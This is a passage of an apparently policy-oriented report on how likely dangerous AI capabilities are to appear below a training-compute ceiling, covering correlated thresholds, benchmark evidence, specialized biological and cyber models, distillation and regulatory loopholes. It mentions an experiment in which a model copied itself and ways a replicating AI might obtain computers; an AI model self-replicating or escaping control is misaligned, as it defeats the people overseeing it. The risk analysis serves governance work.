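Correlations probably differ between pairs of capabilities, but an analyst can draw some conclusions without knowing them all. *Path Decompositions of Sparse Graphs via Gaussian Sweeps and Faster Exponential Algorithms* (2026), a mathematics paper, restates a result that David Slepian published in 1962: if variables are jointly normal, raising their correlations without changing their variances raises the chance that all of them are above given levels. This means that higher correlations cannot increase the risk of a first crossing below a compute ceiling.

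An analyst can therefore replace every correlation with the smallest one and get an upper limit on the combined risk. *Mass-shifting phenomenon of truncated multivariate normal priors* (2020) uses the same replacement in a statistical proof. If the analyst is confident that every pair has a correlation of at least 0.5, the combined risk for four capabilities at 5% each is at most 14.4%, even if some pairs are much more strongly correlated.

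The inequality compares the correlations pair by pair, so a higher average correlation does not guarantee a lower risk. Suppose that three of the capabilities always cross together and the fourth is independent. Three of the six pairs then have a correlation of 1 and the other three have a correlation of 0, so the average is 0.5. The risk is 1 − 0.95^2, or 9.8%, well below the 14.4% when all six pairs have a correlation of 0.5.

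The inequality can also fail if the uncertainty is not normally distributed. Two thresholds might be correlated mainly because a shared obstacle, such as a shortage of training data, could put both out of reach. They would tend to be high together, but could still behave as if they were independent at low amounts of compute. The overall correlation would then make the ceiling look safer than it is.

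### Why shared uncertainty can still raise the risk

Slepian's inequality assumes that the separate curves stay fixed. In practice, adding a source of shared uncertainty makes the thresholds more correlated but also widens every curve, and the widening can affect the first crossing more than the added correlation does.

In a forecast, an error in the rate of efficiency progress affects all the thresholds and grows with time. Ho personally estimated that efficiency improves about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50 times. If the rate stays constant, a normal curve with that interval on the log10 scale has a standard deviation of 0.55 orders of magnitude one year ahead and 1.09 two years ahead. The table adds this error to the example with a correlation of 0.2, assuming that regulators lower the ceiling tenfold each year so that it stays the same distance below the central estimates.

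| Date of the estimate | Standard deviation of E | Correlation | Chance for each capability | Chance for at least one of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 0.40 | 0.20 | 5% | 17% |
| One year ahead | 0.68 | 0.42 | 8% | 23% |
| Two years ahead | 1.16 | 0.68 | 15% | 31% |

The correlation more than triples over the two years, and the risk nearly doubles. If the thresholds two years ahead were independent but had the same wide curves, the risk would be 47%, so the correlation does lower the risk. But the uncertainty that causes the correlation raises the risk by more. Poor forecasts of efficiency are therefore not a reason to raise the ceiling, even though they make the thresholds more correlated.

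### The lower tail

A cautious ceiling is at the low end of every curve, where the risk from each capability is small. Under a normal model, correlation makes the least difference there. The table compares independence with a correlation of 0.5 for four capabilities at different levels of risk. Its last column gives the chance that a second capability's threshold is below the ceiling if the first one's is.

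| Chance for each capability | At least one, independent | At least one, correlation 0.5 | Reduction in risk | Chance for a second, if one is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 59.0% | 44.4% | 25% | 44% |
| 5% | 18.5% | 14.4% | 22% | 24% |
| 1% | 3.94% | 3.36% | 15% | 13% |
| 0.1% | 0.399% | 0.371% | 7% | 5% |

As the ceiling moves down, simultaneous crossings become rarer relative to single ones, and the result approaches the independent case. Correlation therefore shifts the low end of the first-crossing distribution less than its median. For four identical curves, each with a median of 10^26 FLOP and a standard deviation of one order of magnitude, a correlation of 0.5 raises the median of the first crossing from 10^25 to about 10^25.3 FLOP. The compute level with a 5% chance of a crossing below it increases by less than a fifth, from 10^23.77 to 10^23.84 FLOP.

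This result comes from the shape of the normal curve, which makes extreme values of E very rare. Tail dependence is the tendency of variables to reach extreme values together. *Tail Dependence of Factor Models*, a finance paper about stocks that share a market factor, shows that a normal factor produces no tail dependence in the limit. A factor with a power-law distribution, in which extreme values are much more common, can produce it, provided that the specific parts do not have even fatter tails. *Investigating Extreme Dependences* summarizes the condition as a sufficiently "wild" factor.

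A wild factor could be a discovery that cuts the training compute for every capability a hundredfold. Suppose the shared error E and each specific error Si have the same power-law distribution, with finite variance, so that the correlation between thresholds is 0.5, as in the table. An extremely low threshold then almost always has a single cause, which is equally likely to be a large shared error or a large specific one. If each capability has a 0.1% chance of being below the ceiling, about 0.05% comes from the shared error and 0.05% from its specific error. The chance that at least one of the four capabilities is below the ceiling is about 0.05% + 4 × 0.05%, or 0.25%, compared with 0.37% under the normal model.

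The correlation alone therefore does not determine the risk at a cautious ceiling. Nobody has enough data on sudden gains in training efficiency to say how heavy the tail of E is. The normal model is the more cautious choice in this comparison, but only because both models use the same separate probabilities.

If the analyst drew the curves without considering a sudden discovery, the analyst has to raise the separate probabilities before combining them. Suppose there is a 1% chance of a discovery that would bring all four thresholds below the ceiling, and each threshold otherwise has an independent 5% chance of being below it. Including the discovery raises each separate probability to 5.95% and the combined risk from 18.5% to 19.4%. Treating the 5.95% probabilities as independent would count the same discovery four times.

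### What benchmark scores show

The best data on how abilities vary together come from benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks used to score models. Epoch AI compared 15 of them, using pairs with at least five models in common. It measured how similarly two benchmarks rank the models, and the median rank correlation was 0.73. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories.

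Part of this agreement comes from models improving over time. As Epoch AI points out, models released years apart rank similarly on almost any benchmark, because the newer model is better at nearly everything. One of the benchmarks covers models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025. Two unrelated abilities would look correlated over that period if both improved.

Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, tried to remove this effect by subtracting the average trend over time from each score. The average correlation fell from 0.82 to 0.71. The first principal component, which is the weighted combination of scores that explains the most variation between models, explained 77% of that variation, down from 90%. The trend over time therefore accounts for some of the agreement but not most of it, though only 19 models had complete data.

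Model size is another common cause. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) studied open models on 19 text-based tasks. Accounting for the number of parameters reduced the average rank correlation between tasks from 0.64 to 0.48 and made some pairs slightly negatively correlated.

Researchers disagree about how many separate abilities benchmark scores reflect. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) found that a single factor explained 75% of the variance in the scores of 156 models on 10 benchmarks. Ruan and colleagues found that the first component explained nearly 80% of the variance, and that three components together explained about 97%.

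Other studies found less uniformity among capabilities. Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) analysed 29 older models in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* and found separate factors for comprehension, language modelling and reasoning, with correlations of only 0.22 to 0.51 between them. Kearns found five factors in the data, or six after accounting for size, and concluded that the dominant factor in the usual analysis largely reflects scale.

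The choice of tests and models explains some of the disagreement. The *ADELE technical blog* argues that this kind of analysis needs a set of tests broad enough to cover most of the relevant abilities, which existing studies of language models lack. Krakauer found that, on four benchmarks, the first component explained 92% of the variance among models from 2023 and early 2024, but 64% among those released from September 2024, when companies began to train models specifically for reasoning. The later group contained only four models, so the drop is weak evidence of specialization.

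Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes a possible second factor. The first component captured about half the variance in benchmark scores. Models scored higher on the second if they were good at agentic tasks (acting on a computer over many steps) but weaker at vision and mathematics, though this component was of borderline statistical significance. Epoch called it "Claudiness" because Anthropic's Claude models scored highest on it.

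### From scores to thresholds

None of these figures can be used directly in the formula for the first crossing. Onset compute is about efficiency, so we need to know whether, among models trained with the same amount of compute, those that are unusually good at biology are also unusually good at cyber offence. Comparing a large model with a small one doesn't show this, because they would differ on both abilities even if the two were unrelated at equal compute.

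The correlation of 0.48 that Kearns found is the closest published figure. It is probably too high here, because two models with the same number of parameters can have very different training compute if one was trained on more text. His tasks were also more alike than growing a virus and hiding from network defenders are. But the figure could also be too low, because random noise in the scores makes correlations look weaker than they are.

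An analyst also does not know which score corresponds to a dangerous level. This uncertainty is mostly specific to each capability, so it widens the curves without making them move together. Suppose that uncertainty about efficiency alone gave the thresholds a correlation of 0.48. If uncertainty about the required scores added the same amount of variance again, independently for each capability, the correlation would halve to 0.24.

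Epoch AI describes two possible reasons why scores are correlated. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability drives performance on very different tasks, so anything that improves that ability improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, developers work on each ability separately, and the scores rise together because customers want models that can do everything. Epoch AI considers the second component slight evidence for the contingent world, and the large sums companies spend on specialized training data potentially stronger evidence.

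The deep and contingent worlds look much the same in a table of scores, but they have different implications for a ceiling on compute. The thresholds share most of their uncertainty in a deep world, but less in a contingent one, where a breakthrough in training for cyber offence need not help with biology. A developer who could no longer use more compute might also concentrate on one ability instead of trying to improve everything. The correlation measured among general-purpose models would then be a poor guide to what that developer could achieve.

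Burnell and colleagues found that models trained to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning but worse at predicting ordinary text. This is a small example of how a change in training methods can help one ability while harming another. A single shared efficiency term cannot represent such a change.

The evidence makes a positive correlation likely but does not establish a strong one. A correlation of 0.2 to 0.5 seems reasonable for thresholds today, rising towards 0.7 for forecasts two years ahead because of the shared uncertainty about efficiency. These numbers are judgements, since nobody has measured the correlation directly. For four capabilities at 5% each, they imply a 12% to 17% risk that at least one threshold is crossed. Assuming independence would give 18.5%, a modest overestimate, while treating all the thresholds as one would give 5%, which is much too low.

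### When one capability requires another

Thresholds depend on each other more directly when a model cannot reach one without having reached another. For example, if replication requires the level of cyber offence on the list, replication can never come first and drops out of the minimum. With three independent capabilities at 5% each instead of four, the risk is 14.3% instead of 18.5%.

The requirement also limits the curves. Every model that can replicate has also reached the cyber threshold, so the probability for replication cannot exceed the probability for cyber offence at any amount of compute. The illustrative cyber curve gives a 2% chance at 10^25 FLOP. An analyst who gives replication a 5% chance at that level contradicts the claim that replication requires cyber offence, and has to change one of the estimates or drop the claim.

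The claim is doubtful at the levels discussed so far. A replicating model could rent computers with stolen money or take over poorly protected household devices. In Palisade's experiment, a 27-billion-parameter model copied itself even though its estimated training compute was below the whole range for High cyber capability. The experiment did not show full replication, but it showed that copying needs less hacking skill than the High level. Replication probably requires some cyber ability, but the replication threshold has to stay in the calculation unless the required level is the same one that appears on the list.

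An analyst who is unsure whether replication requires the listed level of cyber offence can calculate the risk for both cases and weight the results. With a 60% chance that it does, and the same separate probabilities in both cases, the risk is 0.6 × 14.3% + 0.4 × 18.5%, or 16%.

### When one capability lowers the other thresholds

Automated AI research, once reached, would lower the other thresholds, but other dangerous abilities might not. For example, a model that stole a company's training recipe would not lower any onset compute, because onset compute already assumes the best recipe available anywhere.

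If a model trained below the ceiling automates AI research, the later fall in the other thresholds does not change the first crossing. But if the threshold for AI research is low today, an analyst should expect the other thresholds to be low next year.

The calculation changes if a model that the ceiling does not cover does the research. A developer might have trained a model with 10^27 FLOP before a ceiling of 10^26 took effect, or a country outside the agreement might have trained one. Such a model could improve training methods until a run below the ceiling was enough to reach a biological or cyber threshold. This would add to the risk of a first crossing, because no model below the ceiling would have automated AI research first.

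A model outside the ceiling could greatly raise the chance that a dangerous capability appears below it. Suppose that the thresholds for biology, cyber offence and replication are independent, each with a 5% chance of falling below the ceiling and a standard deviation of one order of magnitude. The chance that at least one falls below it is 14%. If a model outside the ceiling makes training ten times more efficient than regulators had planned for, each separate chance rises to 26% and the combined chance to 59%. The analyst should therefore include the possible contribution of existing large models in the estimate of E, even if the ceiling bans new ones.

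Even models that speed up research only slightly can lower the other thresholds, so the effect can also begin before full automation. Ho and colleagues suggest that their common scale could reveal a rapid acceleration in capabilities, which might be a sign that AI is automating research. To separate that from the effect of larger training runs, regulators would need to know the models' training compute as well as their scores. They could then lower the ceiling if thresholds started to fall faster than expected, but only after some of the fall had happened.

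## Small and specialized models that can cross below the ceiling

The curves so far describe general-purpose models, which tend to improve at everything with more training. A program that designs proteins, or a small model that looks for software flaws, could reach one capability threshold in a different way and with far less training compute. A general ceiling might not affect such a model.

### What "small" can mean

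People call a model small for at least four reasons, but a ceiling measures only how much compute its training took. RoseTTAFold, a 2021 program that predicts protein shapes, is small by this measure. Its training took at most 3.7 × 10^20 FLOP, which a single A100 chip at full speed could perform in about two weeks.

Others call a model "small" when it has few active parameters, the ones it uses for each token, because running it then takes little compute. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b uses 5.1 billion of its roughly 120 billion parameters per token. Training it still took about 5 × 10^24 FLOP, half as much as DeepSeek-V4-Pro, because a developer can use a lot of compute to train a model that needs little to run.

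A model trained on a single domain can take a lot of compute, even if it can do little outside that domain. Training the largest version of ESM3, a protein model, took just over 10^24 FLOP, about the limit for general-purpose models under MIRI's draft agreement.

Finally, a developer can derive a small model from a larger one by distillation or by fine-tuning a copy. The last training run may use little compute, even though the model inherits abilities that took far more to produce.

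Confusing these meanings leads to mistakes about onset compute. A model with few active parameters may still have needed a lot of training to gain an ability, and a narrow model may still be above the ceiling.

### Biological models and their data

In 2026 Epoch AI published a database of 1,196 biological AI models released since September 2024. Language models extracted most of the entries from scientific papers, and researchers checked the 72 most notable ones by hand. Almost half of the models design proteins or small molecules, and universities built most of them.

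Training compute estimates exist for only a small subset of these models and range from 10^17 to 10^24 FLOP. A ceiling of 10^25 FLOP would not have stopped any of the training runs in that subset. Only 3.2% of the models have any documented safeguards, and the share falls to 1.4% without the database's frontier language models. Epoch AI did not assess whether the safeguards work.

Biological models are not growing quickly towards a general ceiling either. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI used a dataset of 361 biological models to track those with the most training compute at each date. The compute of protein language models, which learn from sequences much as a chatbot learns from text, has grown about 3.7-fold a year since 2021. The compute of specialized models such as AlphaFold, which predict particular properties of proteins, has grown about 2.2-fold a year since 2022. Both estimates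 are uncertain, but both are below the fivefold annual growth of frontier language models.

Epoch AI judges that data limits biological models more than compute does, and that compute may matter even less for misuse. The scarce data describes in detail what proteins do, and it covers far fewer proteins than the raw sequence data. Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* estimated that public databases held about 7 billion protein sequences, roughly ten times as many as the leading models of the time had used.

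The onset compute of a language model falls mainly as training methods improve, which affects all four capabilities. A biological model's onset compute could fall suddenly when a laboratory publishes a new set of measurements, while the thresholds for cyber offence and AI research stay where they were. Most of the uncertainty about biological models is therefore specific to them.

### How much compute ESM3 took

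ESM3 comes in three sizes, with 1.4, 7 and 98 billion parameters. Anyone can download the smallest, but its developer, EvolutionaryScale, offers the other two only through an online service. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) states that the smallest version took 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP to train.

*Simulating 500 million years of evolution with a language model* (2024), the preprint that introduced ESM3, gives that figure for the largest version of the model, which has 98 billion parameters. EvolutionaryScale's announcement, *ESM3*, also gives a figure of over 10^24 FLOP for the 98-billion-parameter version.

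The usual rule confirms this. The training data contained 771 billion unique tokens, so one pass through them with the largest model takes

6 × (9.8 × 10^10) × (7.71 × 10^11) = 4.5 × 10^23 FLOP

and the reported total corresponds to about 2.4 passes, which is plausible. One pass with the smallest model takes only 6.5 × 10^21 FLOP, so it would have needed about 165 passes to reach the same total. If it also made between one and 2.4 passes, it took roughly 10^22 FLOP, about a hundredth of the published figure.

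The error affects the conclusion about regulation. Qureshi and colleagues place the downloadable version ten times above an EU threshold of 10^23 FLOP, but it works out to about ten times below. A compute limit is therefore least likely to cover the version that is easiest to misuse.

### What more compute adds

In the journal version of the ESM3 paper, Hayes et al. (2025) asked the models to design proteins in which several distant amino acids come together around a target molecule. The table shows the share of tasks each model solved within 128 attempts, before and after fine-tuning on such tasks.

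| Model | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| ESM3, 1.4 billion parameters | 15% | 19% |
| ESM3, 7 billion parameters | 19% | 37% |
| ESM3, 98 billion parameters | 27% | 66% |
| RFdiffusion | 48% | not applicable |

Larger versions of ESM3 did better, so scale helps with protein design, but ranking these models by training compute would give the wrong order. After fine-tuning, the 7-billion-parameter ESM3 beat the 98-billion-parameter version that had not been fine-tuned. RFdiffusion, a design program derived from RoseTTAFold, also beat the 98-billion-parameter version before fine-tuning.

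The task is harmless and sets no bound on a dangerous threshold. But it suggests that the curve for specialized biological models should be wide, with some probability at very small amounts of compute, because training method and data choice can outweigh a large difference in scale.

Evo 2, a genome model with 40 billion parameters from the Arc Institute, shows how much the choice of training data matters. Its developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include animals and plants. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues report in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026) that, as a result, Evo 2 was poor at predicting how changes to the genomes of human viruses affect them. Some of the same researchers then fine-tuned it on viruses that infect humans. The new version was better at predicting sequences it had not seen and at identifying variants of the COVID-19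 virus that escape immunity.

EvolutionaryScale similarly removed virus data from the training set of its open model, along with some proteins from organisms on a US government list of dangerous agents, according to the model's information page, *esm3-sm-open-v1*. But Epoch AI points out that someone with a model's weights can restore the lost ability by fine-tuning on the missing data.

Two versions of a model can have almost the same training compute but differ in the ability a regulator cares about. Better prediction, though, is still much less than the ability to design a dangerous virus.

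### Whether biological tools are dangerous by themselves

Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024), in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, found no known case of anyone using a biological AI tool to cause real harm. They argue that the tools still perform unexpectedly poorly even at the core tasks they were built for, and that using them well takes expertise, materials and laboratory staff. A design on a computer is harmless until someone makes it, and making a new pathogen is difficult even for a state programme. They conclude that the immediate risk is limited and comes mainly from governments and other highly skilled users.

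Qureshi and colleagues divide an attack into seven steps, from forming the intention to releasing the agent, and judge that ESM3 could make four of them easier. They cite a mathematical argument that help with several steps can matter even if no single step becomes easy. Suppose an attacker must succeed at every step, and a tool raises the chance of success at each of four steps by a fifth. The overall chance of success then roughly doubles (1.2^4 ≈ 2.1).

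The factor of a fifth is invented, and nobody has published a measurement that could replace it. Qureshi and colleagues relied on their own judgement of which steps a tool could help with. The calculation also leaves the other three steps as hard as before, which is Peppin and colleagues' main point, and the very small chance remains small even when doubled.

The disagreement depends on the level of the capability threshold. A protein model that can't take questions in ordinary language is unlikely to help a novice, so it is a weak candidate for the lower biological level. OpenAI's Critical level covers help for experts, who already have the skills that Peppin and colleagues consider necessary. A small but nonzero probability seems right for specialized tools at that level, because so little testing has been done. Only 2.3% of the models in Epoch AI's database have a reported evaluation of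 a dangerous ability.

### Small models that recognize software flaws

In April 2026, Anthropic described serious software flaws that Claude Mythos Preview had found. The same month, Fort reported in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that much cheaper models could recognize some of them. Fort works for AISLE, a company that uses AI to find and repair security flaws. He gave eight models the function that contains a 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system and asked them to assess the function's security.

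All eight models found the flaw, including gpt-oss-20b, which has only 3.6 billion active parameters. Six of the eight have open weights, but not all six are small. DeepSeek R1, for example, has 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active.

Only gpt-oss-120b fully worked out a subtler, 27-year-old flaw in the OpenBSD operating system. Qwen3 32B described the code as robust. Codestral 2508 also failed, so being built for programming did not help it here. If Alibaba trained Qwen3 32B on 33 trillion tokens, the number DeepSeek used for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the training took 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, slightly more than for gpt-oss-120b. The results would then show that two models with similar training compute can differ widely on the same task.

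Fort concludes that the system around a model matters more than the model. AISLE has a commercial interest in this conclusion because it sells such a system and does not depend on any one developer's models. But it published the full transcripts, so others can check what the models wrote.

The main objection is that Fort showed the models the relevant code, while Mythos Preview had to find the flaws in large collections of software, where an attacker may have to search hundreds of thousands of files. Fort says his tests do not show that open models could find and exploit the flaws from start to finish.

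Soon after publication, a reader also pointed out that gpt-oss-20b still reported a flaw after developers had repaired the code. Fort repeated the test three times with six models. All six found the original flaw every time, but only gpt-oss-120b recognized the repaired code as safe every time. Three models, including gpt-oss-20b, wrongly reported a flaw in the repaired code in every run.

False alarms matter much more in a real search than in a test of one function. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions, 10 of which contain a serious flaw. A model that finds every flaw but also flags a third of the safe functions would produce 3,330 false reports along with the 10 real ones. Even for gpt-oss-120b, three runs without a false alarm exclude only false-alarm rates above 63% at 95% confidence.

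A good system can remove many of these errors. Fort says Anthropic's own set-up let Mythos Preview test suspected bugs with software that detects when a program crashes. A cheap model could use the same check, and an attacker could run that model on far more code for the same money. It is therefore reasonable to expect small models to become more useful, but nobody has shown that adding such a check closes the gap to Mythos Preview.

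An attacker has to find a flaw, confirm it and turn it into a working attack, so the hardest step sets the onset compute for the whole operation. The AISLE test gives an upper bound of about 5 × 10^24 FLOP for explaining a subtle flaw in code that someone else has already selected. This is compatible with the estimate of 10^25.4 to 10^26.2 FLOP for OpenAI's High level of cyber offence, because that level requires much more than explaining a flaw. The result is a small reason to expect an earlier crossing, but it is not evidence that a model trained with 10^22 or 10^23 FLOP could be dangerous.

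### Fine-tuning and distillation

About one in five of the biological models in Epoch AI's database (253 of 1,196) began as another model. Developers fine-tuned 58 of them from versions of ESM-2, an earlier protein model. Counting only the last training run would greatly understate the compute used to produce such a model.

Fine-tuning starts from an existing model's weights, so the missing compute is easy to identify and a rule can add the runs together. Without such a rule, a developer under a ceiling of 10^25 FLOP could train a model almost to the limit, start a new run from the resulting weights, and repeat until the total reached 10^26.

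Heim and Koessler would leave fine-tuning out of the compute count, partly because regulators would have to measure it again each time another developer adapted the model. That is sensible for a filter that decides which models deserve a closer look. But a ceiling gives developers a much stronger reason to split up their training, so it needs to cover all the compute that went into the same set of weights.

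Distillation is harder to account for, because the student model inherits only the teacher's outputs. Suppose a student with 5 billion active parameters trains on 10 trillion tokens, and a teacher with 200 billion active parameters wrote a tenth of them. The teacher itself took 10^26 FLOP to train. Writing a token takes about two operations per parameter, so the possible totals are:

| What the rule counts | Training compute of the student |
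|---|---|
| The student's own training | 3 × 10^23 FLOP |
| Also the teacher's work in writing the data | 7 × 10^23 FLOP |
| Also the teacher's training | about 10^26 FLOP |

The EU's AI Act suggests counting the compute used to generate synthetic data, which in this example slightly more than doubles the total. Counting the compute used to train the teacher raises it much more. But adding all of that compute to every student's total would be impractical, because many ordinary models are trained partly on text generated by other models, and their developers may not know which models generated it.

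This gap matters more because a ceiling introduced now would not remove the large models that already exist. Some of them have public weights and could serve as teachers. If regulators chose 10^24 FLOP, developers could still distill from DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which was trained with ten times as much compute.

An estimate of onset compute should therefore state whether it assumes that developers have access to existing teacher models. For a ceiling that takes effect soon, the realistic assumption is that they do. The curves for all four capabilities then have more probability at small amounts of compute than they would if AI development had started under the ceiling.

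Heim and Koessler expected in 2024 that improvements made after the main training run would not let a model match others trained with orders of magnitude more compute. That may hold for a developer working alone, but a distilled student benefits from the compute another developer used to train the teacher model, so their argument is less reassuring for distilled models.

### A floor under the risk

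Specialized models limit how much a lower ceiling can achieve. In an invented example, general-purpose models have a 12% chance of a crossing below 10^25 FLOP, and specialized models have an independent 15% chance. The chance of at least one is

1 − 0.88 × 0.85 = 25%

Suppose lowering the ceiling to 10^24 FLOP cuts the general risk to 1.5% but the specialized risk only to 13%. The combined risk is then about 14%. The table extends the example to lower ceilings.

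| Ceiling (FLOP) | General models | Specialized models | At least one crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 12% | 15% | 25% |
| 10^24 | 1.5% | 13% | 14% |
| 10^23 | 0.1% | 10% | 10% |
| 10^22 | near 0% | 7% | 7% |

The first tenfold reduction in the ceiling removes 11 percentage points of risk, almost all of it from general models. After that, hardly any general-model risk remains, so the total falls only as slowly as the risk from specialized models. That risk falls slowly because most specialized models already use far less compute than any of these ceilings allow. At a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP, the combined risk is between 13% and 14.5%, however the risks from general and specialized models are related.

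Each further reduction would also heavily restrict general-purpose models. According to Epoch AI, xTrimoPGLM-100B, a protein model trained with about 6 × 10^23 FLOP, is roughly at the scale of GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. A ceiling of 10^23 FLOP would therefore outlaw general-purpose models of that scale and, in the example, still leave a 10% risk.

The height of the floor depends on the dispute about biological tools. An analyst who agrees with Peppin and colleagues might put the specialized risk at 1% instead of 13% to 15%. Lowering the ceiling from 10^25 to 10^24 FLOP would then cut the total risk from 13% to 2.5%, a much greater benefit from the same restriction. Better tests of specialized tools would therefore help determine how low a general ceiling is worth setting.

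### A general model with a specialized tool

Treating the two kinds of model as separate routes still leaves out using them together. A language model can explain a biological tool, write the code to run it and interpret the results. Peppin and colleagues mention this possibility but found few experiments on it. Epoch AI's database already has a category for research agents that can use biological tools.

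A general model and a specialized tool can be dangerous together even if neither exceeds the compute ceiling. A language model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and RoseTTAFold are both below a ceiling of 10^25 FLOP, and their combined compute is too, because RoseTTAFold contributes less than a twenty-thousandth of the total. No single number for training compute can represent what the pair can do. The danger depends on having both a good enough general model and a suitable tool.

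The simplest correction is to define a general model's onset compute assuming it has the best tools available. Suppose the threshold for helping experts has a median of 10^26.4 FLOP without tools and a standard deviation of 1.2 orders of magnitude. The chance of a crossing below 10^25 FLOP is then 12%. If tools let a language model reach the threshold with 0.8 orders of magnitude less training compute, the median falls to 10^25.6 and the chance rises to 31%. The 0.8 figure is invented, but testers could estimate the real shift by giving several language models the same tasks with and without the tools.

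A lower ceiling would limit the language model, so it would reduce this combined risk, but it would not reduce the risk from specialized tools alone. The combined risk therefore supports a stricter general ceiling, although the floor gives reason to doubt that the ceiling is enough.

### Separate limits for biology

A domain-specific threshold is a separate, usually lower, compute limit for models in one domain. The revoked US executive order, for example, required developers to report any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, but lowered the limit to 10^23 for models trained on "primarily biological sequence data".

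The lower limit covered only models trained "primarily" on biological data. Epoch AI notes that a general model trained with 10^25 FLOP typically uses around ten trillion tokens, which could include every known protein sequence without making biology a majority of the data. Galactica-120B, a language model for science, was trained with more than 10^23 operations on data that included biological databases, but the lower limit probably didn't cover it because most of that data wasn't biological.

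A developer could also exploit the gap. Mixing ESM3's 771 billion tokens with 800 billion tokens of ordinary text would lower the biological share to 49%, which would raise the reporting limit from 10^23 to 10^26. A rule based on the amount of biological data, instead of its share, would avoid this.

The European Commission's guidelines for the EU AI Act treat a model as general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. Models for chess or the weather are outside this definition. The largest ESM3 model passes the compute test but seems to be outside the definition too, because it produces proteins. Only a general-purpose model can be classed as posing systemic risk under the Act, so the stricter duties for such models would not apply to ESM3.

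Qureshi and colleagues argue that the legislators probably did not intend this. The Act names biological sequences as an example of the inputs and outputs that the Commission may consider when deciding whether a model poses systemic risk. The guidelines are also not binding, and the Act never defines "significant generality", so a court could read the term more broadly.

The table applies both sets of rules to five models, as if the rules had been in force when each appeared.

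| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | US limit for biological models | EU test for general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoseTTAFold | at most 3.7 × 10^20 | Below | Fails on compute and language |
| ESM3, smallest version | about 10^22 | Below | Fails on compute and language |
| xTrimoPGLM-100B | 6 × 10^23 | Above | Fails on language |
| ESM3, largest version | 1.07 × 10^24 | Above | Fails on language |
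| Galactica-120B | more than 10^23 | Probably does not apply | Passes |

Heim and Koessler wrote that a limit of this kind makes sense only if risk rises with training compute in the domain and the limit does not cover more developers than regulators can supervise. They were unsure whether biology met either condition, and thought a limit might suit large models trained on biological sequences better than it would suit specialized tools.

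Later evidence supports that distinction. Larger versions of ESM3 designed proteins better, although the gain depended heavily on fine-tuning. Reaching 10^23 FLOP takes about 530 A100 chips running at full speed for a week, which few university groups could do unnoticed. But the limit would have to be about 10^20.5 FLOP to cover RoseTTAFold, and nobody could enforce that because a student with one good chip can reach it. Peppin and colleagues call compute thresholds impractical for biological tools because of these low requirements.

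A limit of 10^23 FLOP for specialized models could still be worthwhile alongside a higher general ceiling. In the invented example, a general ceiling of 10^24 leaves a 14% risk. Adding the lower limit reduces specialized models' contribution from 13% to 10% and the total risk to 11%. Lowering the general ceiling to 10^23 instead would reduce the total by only one more percentage point, and it would ban every general-purpose model between the two limits. A ceiling that exempted narrow models would not achieve the three-point reduction from limiting them.

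Cyber offence has no obvious equivalent. General-purpose models learn from large amounts of code, and a lower limit for models trained mainly on code would mostly restrict ordinary programming assistants. The AISLE test also gives little support for such a limit, since the most specialized models did not do best.

For biology, restricting data may work better than restricting compute. Bloomfield and colleagues propose five levels of control for newly created data, with most biological data staying open. The strictest level covers measurements of changes that make a potential pandemic virus more transmissible or more severe. Researchers at that level would need advance approval and would work inside a secure computing system. If such controls cut the specialized risk in the example from 13% to 5%, the total risk at a general ceiling of 10^24 FLOP would fall to 6%, which is lower than the total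 at a ceiling of 10^22 FLOP without the controls.

The controls would not cover data that is already public. Bloomfield and colleagues also acknowledge that some models use only sequences to predict how well viruses survive and spread, without the functional measurements that the strictest levels are meant to protect. If future models can infer the dangerous properties from public sequences, restricting new measurements would lower the floor much less than in the example.

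## What one crossing reveals about the thresholds still ahead

If developers' declarations are right, AI models have already crossed at least one dangerous threshold. OpenAI has declared that its Critical level for cyber offence has been reached, and in November 2026 Anthropic declared the same for its threshold for automated AI research. No developer has declared that the more severe level for biology has been reached, and nobody has demonstrated full replication. Anyone deciding whether to allow training runs larger than today's needs to know how far away the next crossing is. The next-crossing compute is the smallest onset compute among the capabilities that no model has yet reached.

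The first crossing still matters for a training-compute ceiling far below the compute used for today's largest models. Even if a model trained with 10^27 FLOP can attack well-protected systems, a model trained with 10^25 FLOP may not be able to.

### How the remaining curve changes

An analyst who learns of a crossing knows how much compute it took to reach one threshold and that no model had yet reached the others. In an invented example, the log10 compute thresholds for cyber offence and biology each follow a normal distribution with a mean of 26 and a standard deviation of 1. The cyber threshold turns out to be 25, and a model at that level has not reached the biology threshold. The analyst wants to know the chance that the biology threshold lies between 25 and 25.5, the next half order of magnitude.

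If the two thresholds are independent, the cyber crossing is irrelevant to biology. The analyst only has to remove the part of the biology curve below 25. The original curve has 15.9% of its probability below 25 and 30.9% below 25.5, so the chance is

(0.309 − 0.159) / (1 − 0.159) = 0.150 / 0.841 = 18%

With a correlation of 0.7, the cyber crossing moves the biology curve. The cyber threshold was one standard deviation below its mean, so the mean for biology falls by 0.7, to 25.3. The standard deviation shrinks to √(1 − 0.7²), or 0.714, because part of the uncertainty has gone. The new curve has 33.7% of its probability below 25 and 61.0% below 25.5. Removing the part below 25 gives

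(0.610 − 0.337) / (1 − 0.337) = 0.273 / 0.663 = 41%

The median for biology is 26.2 in the independent case and 25.6 with the correlation. At the combined rate of about 1.5 orders of magnitude a year, the median wait is about ten months in the independent case and five with the correlation.

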